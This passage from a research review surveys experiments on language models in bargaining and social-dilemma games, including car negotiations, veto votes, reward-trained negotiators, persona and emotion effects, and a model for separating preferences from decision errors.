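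In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in negotiations over a car. A buyer and a seller, both played by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each had private, randomly drawn weights on the terms. A skilled negotiator who learns the other side's priorities can concede terms that matter little to them and ask for something valuable in return. The researchers therefore gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, with 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored results from 0, the worst acceptable contract, to 1, the player's ideal.

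| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is about three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude only that the information didn't help the seller.

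The models did take the information in. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the other side in their written reasoning were correct. This is easy when the list is in the prompt, but uninformed agents also beat chance, so they were inferring something from the conversation. But the agents failed to use this information to trade concessions. When an agent moved an offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, the same offer usually brought no improvement on its own priorities. This measure compares an agent's successive offers, so it would miss a concession that the other side reciprocated in its next turn. The final contracts suggest that such reciprocation was rare, since sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't.

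The final price depended strongly on the first price mentioned and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. A template that made both agents state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help. Among informed agents, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the contracts no closer to efficiency.

A fixed taste for fairness or agreement doesn't easily explain why sellers tended to accommodate while buyers held back, since the same model played both roles. The difference would make sense if the model had learned from text that sellers please customers. Liang and Xu's results offer some support for this explanation, because Qwen3-Max was also a much weaker seller than buyer in their results.

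### Asking for too much

A game with a veto gives a sharper test, since failing to plan there can make a proposer too greedy. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and had instructions to get it the best payoff. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. A single "no" gave every group its fallback payoff. These are the payoffs in one of the games:

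| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer chose | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Backward induction is easy here. The requesting group gets 42 if the vote fails, so it will reject an offer of 33. The most the proposer can get from a plan that everyone prefers to a failed vote is 57. Instead, it proposed a plan that would have given it 77. The plan was vetoed, and the proposer got 41.

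Ali ran 60 games of this form in each of two versions. The only difference was that in one version the proposer also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, a number it could have worked out from the payoffs it was shown. Both versions included a reminder that the plan needed three votes. The games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone 6 times without the counts and 31 times with them.

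The voters behaved as the theory assumes. Over both versions, they approved all 37 plans that helped every group, and the threatened group vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. In every game, the threatened group had already asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off. The model had also passed a screening test, picking its own highest-payoff plan in 11 of 12 cases and voting correctly in all 12 cases where its vote was decisive. It could compare payoffs and vote accordingly, but as proposer it mostly didn't use them to predict the vote.

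The counts helped less than the totals suggest. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them in half the games, about as often as the model did with the counts. Only 14 of the model's 31 successful offers were the compromise that gave its own group more, and the other 17 were the plan the requesting group had asked for. A proposer that picked any plan marked with a three would produce this pattern even if it ignored votes.

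This is one model in a small set of games, but the direction of the error suggests that fairness, a wish to agree and fear of rejection don't explain it, since each would have led the proposer to a compromise. DeepSeek 32B made a similar mistake in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment when it advised users to make offers below its own stated minimum.

### Knowing the payoffs and choosing something else

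A model can also identify which option pays it more and still choose the other. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between a safe reward for themselves and paying a fee to uncover a hidden danger facing another agent. Uncovering it always helped the team, but the model received only a share of the team's reward. With a fee of 0.10, for instance, paying was in the model's own interest only if its share was above 45%. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model and tested separately whether each model could identify the option that paid it more.

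All five models in this part of the study answered that question correctly at least 99.7% of the time, but they behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between paying and not paying almost exactly at its own break-even point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where paying lost it money, and its Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%. The Claude models' explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

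The task is about warning of danger, not dividing money, so the percentages don't apply to bargaining. But they do show that a model can calculate correctly and then make a losing choice without having failed at planning. In the veto game, the proposer's error left both its own group and the requesting group worse off than a compromise would have, so a hidden goal is an unlikely explanation. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, somebody gained from the model's sacrifice. The car negotiations are an intermediate case, because the seller's losses were the buyer's gains.

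### A goal the prompt leaves out

Many prompts don't tell the model to maximise anything. The dictator and ultimatum prompts in the altruism experiment, for example, ask the model to decide or propose how to divide $100 without stating a goal. If this ambiguity makes models generous, telling them what to maximise should bring them to the equilibrium.

Telling a model to maximize its payoff doesn't reliably bring it to the equilibrium. GPT-5.4 opened with 40 after being told to earn as many points as possible, and the representatives in the veto game had a similar instruction. Bergemann and colleagues gave each agent a formula for its payoff, a ban on loss-making deals, a procedure for checking each price and advice on hard bargaining. GPT-4.1, selling to o3, still agreed to a price below its cost in 11.5% of the negotiations where no profitable deal existed.

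Words in a prompt are a weak incentive, so Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, in two steps. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a numerical reward after each game, a method called reinforcement learning.

Imitation made the models tougher bargainers. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22% to 41%. The models also improved against o3-mini, which they had not faced in training. The gains were largest on cheap goods, where the 8B buyer's share rose from 2% to 32%. In most cases, though, the tougher models closed fewer deals. For example, the 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%.

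The reward step reversed both changes. The 14B seller closed 99% of possible deals but got 40% of the surplus, almost the same share as before any training. The 8B buyer's share fell back to 20%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hold out from imitation and to close deals from the reward, so the two steps cancelled out.

The share counts only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it doesn't show on its own whether the reward made the models worse at earning money. Multiplying it by the deal rate gives the fraction of all the available surplus that a model captured. For the 14B seller, that fraction was about 38% at the start. After imitation it was at most 34%, since the trained sellers' share didn't exceed 68% for any price group. After the reward step it was 40%, so the seller earned more by bargaining softly than by holding out. The 8B buyer earned less by bargaining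 softly. It captured 28% after imitation, but after the reward step it could have captured at most 20%, even if it had closed every deal.

The reward was also an imperfect stand-in for payoff. Surplus could contribute at most 1 point out of 2.5, with the rest awarded for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers. Walking away correctly earned zero for surplus, but a deal at a loss also earned zero when it should have been penalized. When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller accepted a loss against GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after the reward step. Against o3-mini the final rate was 6.5%. Training on this reward does little to discourage bad deals, and the model's readiness to agree reflects the scoring rule.

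Rewarding payoff changes how models bargain, but this pilot doesn't show that it leads them to the equilibrium. The pilot used one opponent and one training algorithm. Neither side knew the other's limit, which makes the equilibrium much harder to specify than in the ultimatum game.

### What the evidence can tell apart

The lack of a stated goal is the easiest explanation to reject as a complete account, because models explicitly told to maximise their payoff still depart from the equilibrium in both directions. Sensible caution about human responders can explain many proposers' offers to people, but not dictator gifts or refusals at the end of a game.

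In the veto game, poor use of known payoffs is clearly distinct from generosity, because a generous proposer would have earned more. In ordinary ultimatum games the two are hard to tell apart, since a proposer who offers 60% may be kind or may not have considered what the responder would accept. A researcher could guarantee in the prompt that any offer of 1 point or more will be accepted. If the model still offered half, the researcher could add the payoff from each offer to the prompt, as Ali did with the counts, and see whether the offer changed.

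Post-training and imitation are the hardest explanations to separate, and no experiment described here separates them. Shapira and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the same models, but had them respond to other players' offers and scored them on how well they matched people. Having the same models make offers, and comparing the average for each version, would show whether post-training raises or lowers offers. If researchers also found in base Llama the internal direction that changes how much Llama gives, it would mean that post-training did not create that direction, though it could have strengthened it.

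## Do the inferred weights hold in other prompts and other games?

A researcher who reports an envy weight of 0.25 for a model may mean only that this weight fits the choices it was estimated from, or also that it would stay the same if someone reworded the prompt, or that it predicts what the model will do in a game with different rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a weight can pass one test and fail the others.

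For any single acceptance threshold below half, some value of α reproduces it exactly, so the match is not evidence for the utility function. The function is tested only when one pair of weights has to explain several choices, and some models fail that test. Mistral 7B, for example, would refuse as responder the share it keeps as proposer.

A more demanding check is to estimate the weights from some questions and use them to predict the answers to others. With language models, the researcher has to set aside whole questions, not just some of the answers to each one. If a model gives the same answer to a question 50 times, weights fitted to 25 of those answers will predict the other 25 perfectly, even if they would fail on a new offer.

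### Changing the words

A paraphrase doesn't change the payoffs, so it shouldn't change the weights, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, disguising the dictator game or repeating a reminder to respond as a human changed how much some models gave or offered, and instructions about patience changed prices. Weights estimated from a single wording therefore have an unknown margin of error. Araujo and Uhlig found that the weights also change with pot size and opponent.

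A persona is a larger change, because it specifies what sort of player the model should be. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, gave six models one of three personas (greedy, fair or selfless) and had them divide 10 dollars. The models, all now superseded, included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They played 2,700 games, covering every pairing of personas. If the responder refused, the same proposer could make another offer, for up to five rounds. Delay did not reduce the payoff, so refusing an early offer was much safer than in the ordinary ultimatum game.

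The personas strongly affected the kind of offer the models chose. Before each opening offer, the proposer picked a strategy from a list. Greedy proposers picked a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair proposers a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers a generous one in 740 of 899. Changing the prompt template made no significant difference to the results.

Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70% of the pot, a threshold based on their own rule of thumb, but greedy proposers kept 60 to 64% on average. They suggest that training for cooperation makes the models less greedy, although they did not test any base models. Some of the shortfall could also come from haggling, since these are final shares and a proposer may have conceded after a refusal. Haggling can't explain all of it, because greedy proposers' opening offers also missed the expected range,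 by about 60 cents more than fair proposers' offers missed an equal split.

The same experiment varied how the models reasoned. Some prompts asked for theory of mind, which means working out what a player believes, wants and intends. Asking proposers to consider the other player's mind brought their offers about 16 cents closer to the expected range than asking them to think step by step. Asking for no reasoning brought them 14 cents closer, so considering the other player added almost nothing over no reasoning. The benefit looked larger for accepted offers. But when Yadav and colleagues accounted for results from similar games not being independent, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, while the effects of the personas largely remained.

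Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, varied selfishness in smaller steps, using prompts based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how readily someone pursues their own interest at others' expense. Across 17 open models and about 400,000 decisions, fair offers declined steadily over five levels of increasing selfishness. A model's guilt weight therefore depends on which profile the researcher assigned. The steady decline also means that the models could at least tell which profiles were more selfish, and didn't just switch between a kind character and a greedy one.

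### Sad and disgusted responders

People in a sad mood reject unfair offers more often than people in a neutral one. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They asked the model to accept or reject every whole-dollar offer below half the pot, for pots of 5 to 15 dollars (47 combinations). They induced emotions either by telling the model in a prompt to feel the emotion or by directly changing the model's internal activity, much like the generous and selfish steering of Llama described earlier.

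Sadness and disgust both raised the rejection rate of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They had the same effect on most of the other models, though not on one version of the open model Olmo3-7B. Reasoning models also gave away more as dictators when researchers induced sadness, whichever method they used. Both Fehr-Schmidt weights, α and β, would appear to rise with a change of mood, as they did when researchers steered Llama towards generosity.

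However, the rejection rate is an average over all the offers, so it can rise without any change in α. Suppose a responder with α = 0.25 receives offers of 10, 20 and 30% of the pot. If its precision κ falls from 50 to 10, its average rejection rate rises from 36% to 41%, only because its choices have become more random. This is plausible because Tak and colleagues found that emotions made Qwen3's choices slightly less consistent with the basic axioms of rational choice. Comparing rejection rates offer by offer would show whether the threshold had moved.

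Tak and colleagues also point out that the ultimatum game is widely studied, and that its emotional effects are probably well represented in the training data. A model told that it is sad may refuse more offers because its training data describes sad people doing so. Their gambling results fit this explanation. Qwen3 almost never gambled when prompted to feel fear, even mild fear. Changing the model's internal activity had a more gradual effect. The exponent that measures risk aversion, where 1 means indifference to risk, fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8 as the intervention grew stronger.

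### A model of preferences and mistakes

To predict choices in a different game, a researcher has to separate what a player wants from how it plans and errs. A player who keeps everything in a five-round game may be selfish, or may be looking only at the current round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates both together, in what its authors call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function, leaving out a constant that sets the scale, is

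U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − g|X − Y| + eE

X is the player's own money, Y is the other player's money and E is an environmental outcome. The weight m applies to money, g to the gap between the players, and e to the environment. The absolute values of these three weights add up to 1. The altruism share a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the money weight that goes to the other player.

When the environment plays no role, this function contains the Fehr-Schmidt function. Dividing by m and collecting terms gives

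α = g/m − a and β = g/m + a

In this function, an altruistic player has more guilt than envy. Because a can't be negative, the function can't represent a player with more envy than guilt, which is the case Fehr and Schmidt considered normal. Anyone applying it to bargaining would have to allow negative values of a.

Five further parameters describe how the player gets from these preferences to a choice:

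- A discount factor reduces the influence of later rounds. The researchers estimate it from the choices, whereas a bargaining prompt usually assigns one.
- A planning parameter, ω, is the probability that the player considers only the current round.
- Precision works like κ in the logit rule.
- A repetition parameter makes the previous action more or less likely to recur.
- A lapse rate, ε, is the probability of a random choice among the 11 available actions.

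The probability of an action is then

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11

Suppose a player who plans ahead would choose an action 50% of the time, and one who considers only this round would choose it 10% of the time. With ω = 0.2 and ε = 0.11, the predicted probability is 0.89 × 0.42 + 0.01, or 38%. The researchers look for the weights and parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and favor explanations with few mistakes. They acknowledge that there isn't always a unique way to separate preferences from errors.

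### Three games without bargaining

The researchers tested three recent open models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three social dilemmas, games where selfish choices can leave everyone worse off. None of these is a bargaining game, because no player makes an offer or can veto a division.

In the public goods game, players decide how many of their 10 tokens to contribute. A contributed token might return 0.7 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.3 while the pair gains 0.4. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little together. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that overuse can destroy. Games lasted one to five rounds. Choices also affected an environmental outcome that the players saw but that earned them no tokens.

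The other player was a program, and the prompt included its rule, such as always contributing 5 tokens or copying the model's last move. This removes the uncertainty over what the model believes the other player will do, which complicates the ultimatum experiments.

The researchers also gave the models 15 established or newly designed tests of preferences, with a total of 220 questions. These included dictator choices and trade-offs between money and an environmental cause. The researchers ran everything without a persona and then with 24 personas. For example, one persona cared only about its own money, and another valued the environment and a larger gap between the players.

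### Do stated preferences predict play?

Without a persona, the preference tests and the games gave very different weights. All three models weighted the other player's money about as heavily as their own on the tests, but the estimated altruism share was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, while the weight on the payoff gap was near zero in both settings.

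The tests imply Fehr-Schmidt weights of about −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, while the games imply that both are about 0. Players with these two sets of weights would behave differently as dictators when giving creates extra money. But both would accept every positive offer as ultimatum responders, so an ultimatum experiment couldn't distinguish them from responders' choices alone.

The models took more for themselves in the games than the tests predicted. Poor planning can't explain the gap, because the comparison used only the last round, when there is no future to plan for. The kind of recipient might explain it. The tests describe a passive person who receives tokens, while in the games the other player follows a fixed rule that the model can read. A model that shares more with people than with machines could give both sets of answers without being inconsistent. The experiment didn't vary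 the kind of recipient separately from the task.

### Do weights from one game predict another?

Within each game, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They kept all repetitions of a scenario together so that repeated answers couldn't inflate the result. The fitted model predicted choices better than assuming an ideal player who pursued exactly the persona's goals. It also did better than a version that kept those goals fixed and estimated only the mistakes. The language models therefore departed systematically from their instructions, and these departures helped to predict new choices.

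The researchers then used the weights and behavioural parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The transferred model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as the ideal player did. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and when predicting Muse's public-good contributions from its common-pool choices. Data from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for all three models. The weights from one game were generally closer to those from another game than to the results of the preference tests, especially for money and the environment.

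This is better evidence of predictive power than any available for bargaining, but the ideal player is an easy baseline to beat because it puts almost all its probability on one action and so scores very poorly whenever a model does something else. The advantage is smaller when measured by the share of actions predicted correctly, which is a fairer comparison.

Much of the success may also come from the personas. A model told to care only about the environment will tend to protect it in all three games, so weights from one game will help predict its choices in the others. The published transfer scores average over the 23 personas with defined goals and leave out the condition with no persona, so they mainly show that assigned priorities carry over. There is less evidence that weights carry over without a persona. In that condition, the weight on altruism was consistently near zero, but the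 weight on the environment was higher in the collective-risk game than in the common-pool game for all three models.

People's behaviour is also hard to predict from one game to another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had the same people play four games, and the inequality weights predicted group behaviour better than individual behaviour.

### The same test for bargaining

An equivalent bargaining test would estimate the weights in a model's objective from its ultimatum choices, then use them unchanged to predict its behaviour in alternating-offer bargaining. The test is simpler for the responder's choices, because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the model thinks an offer is to be accepted.

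Suppose a model refuses ultimatum offers below 17 points out of 100. The table shows the smallest opening offer it should accept in the three-stage game that Fu and colleagues used, and in a version with the discount factors swapped. The figures assume that a responder who refuses will make the counteroffer predicted for selfish players (60 points in one version and 40 in the other) and expects it to succeed. A researcher can ensure this by stating in the prompt that player 1 will accept exactly that amount. The figures also assume that, apart from the money, a deal is worth the same to the responder in either stage.

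| Responder | Ultimatum game | δ1 = 0.6, δ2 = 0.4 | δ1 = 0.4, δ2 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only points | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| α = 0.25, β = 0.25, λ = 0 | 17 | 24 | 37 |
| α = 1, β = 0.25, λ = 50 | 17 | 32 | 44 |
| Refuses anything below 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The last three responders are indistinguishable in the ultimatum game but not when offers alternate. A responder with a fixed rule keeps the same threshold in every column, while one with stable preferences changes its threshold because refusing has become more valuable. The two middle rows differ because a wish to agree offsets envy in the ultimatum game, where refusing rules out a deal. In the other games a deal follows either way, so λ cancels out and the stronger envy raises the threshold. A researcher who assumed λ = 0 would predict a threshold of 24 for a model whose real threshold was 32, and wrongly conclude that its preferences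 had changed.

For proposers, the prompt could state the probability that each offer will be accepted, just as the social-dilemma prompts stated the partner's rule. In both roles, the frozen weights should predict choices better than a simple rule such as "keep the same threshold as before". Comparing them with weights fitted directly to the alternating offers would show how much accuracy is lost by reusing the old weights. The wording should stay the same in both games and then vary in both, since otherwise a failed prediction could be due to either the new rules or the new wording.

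The test can also run in reverse. GPT-5.4's refusals in the Osaka experiment implied an α between 0.25 and 0.7. If that range reflects a stable dislike of getting less than the other player, and λ is 0, the model should reject ultimatum offers below a threshold that lies between 17% and 29% of the pot.

### The model, the role or the instruction?

When a greedy persona lowers a model's guilt weight, it's unclear whether the new weight describes the model, the character it is playing or the user who wrote the prompt.

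The case for attributing the weights to the model rests on behavior that the prompt doesn't explain. Different models given the same persona show different weights. Over the three dilemmas, the correlation between assigned and estimated weights was 0.92 for Gemma and 0.85 for Muse. Greedy proposers in Yadav and colleagues' experiment were also less greedy than expected. A tendency that persists under many instructions is plausibly a property of the model. But there is no special reason to treat the weights a model shows without a persona as its real ones, because an ordinary prompt also assigns a role. Llama 3.3 70B's offers, for example, depended heavily on whether it was playing for itself or advising a user.

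A persona can move the inferred weights across almost their whole range, which suggests that they depend on the role a model is given. Models told to care only about the payoff gap had average weights of −0.99 when told to prefer a larger gap and 0.98 when told to prefer a smaller one. The match was less precise for mixed goals, where assigned money weights of one third and one half produced nearly identical averages of 0.47 and 0.48. For the payoff gap, weights inferred from another game usually matched a model's behaviour better than the assigned weights did, so some departures from the persona recurred from game to game. Someone who wants to predict an AI negotiator should therefore measure the model with the persona it will use.

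Another possibility is that the model aims to do what the user wants, and the weights describe how it understands the request. Tak and colleagues illustrate how Qwen3 reasons after an emotional prompt with an example in which the model calculates that gambling pays more, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. A model could likewise make a greedy offer because it thinks the user wants one. This reading explains why a short instruction can change so much. It is less able to explain the effects of emotions that researchers induce by changing the model's internal activity, since there is no request to follow. It also doesn't easily explain why a persona devoted only to the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game, unless the model failed to see how to carry out the request in the common-pool game.

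Prompts in which the role and the instruction conflict would help to separate their effects. A researcher could tell a responder that it is sad, ask it to earn as much money as possible, and offer it 1 dollar out of 10. A model that follows the request should accept, while one that stays in character should refuse more often than it does in a neutral mood. Tak and colleagues included a request to maximise the payoff in some of their ultimatum prompts, but they averaged rejection rates over the different wordings. Comparing the rates for prompts with and without that request would be a first version of this test.
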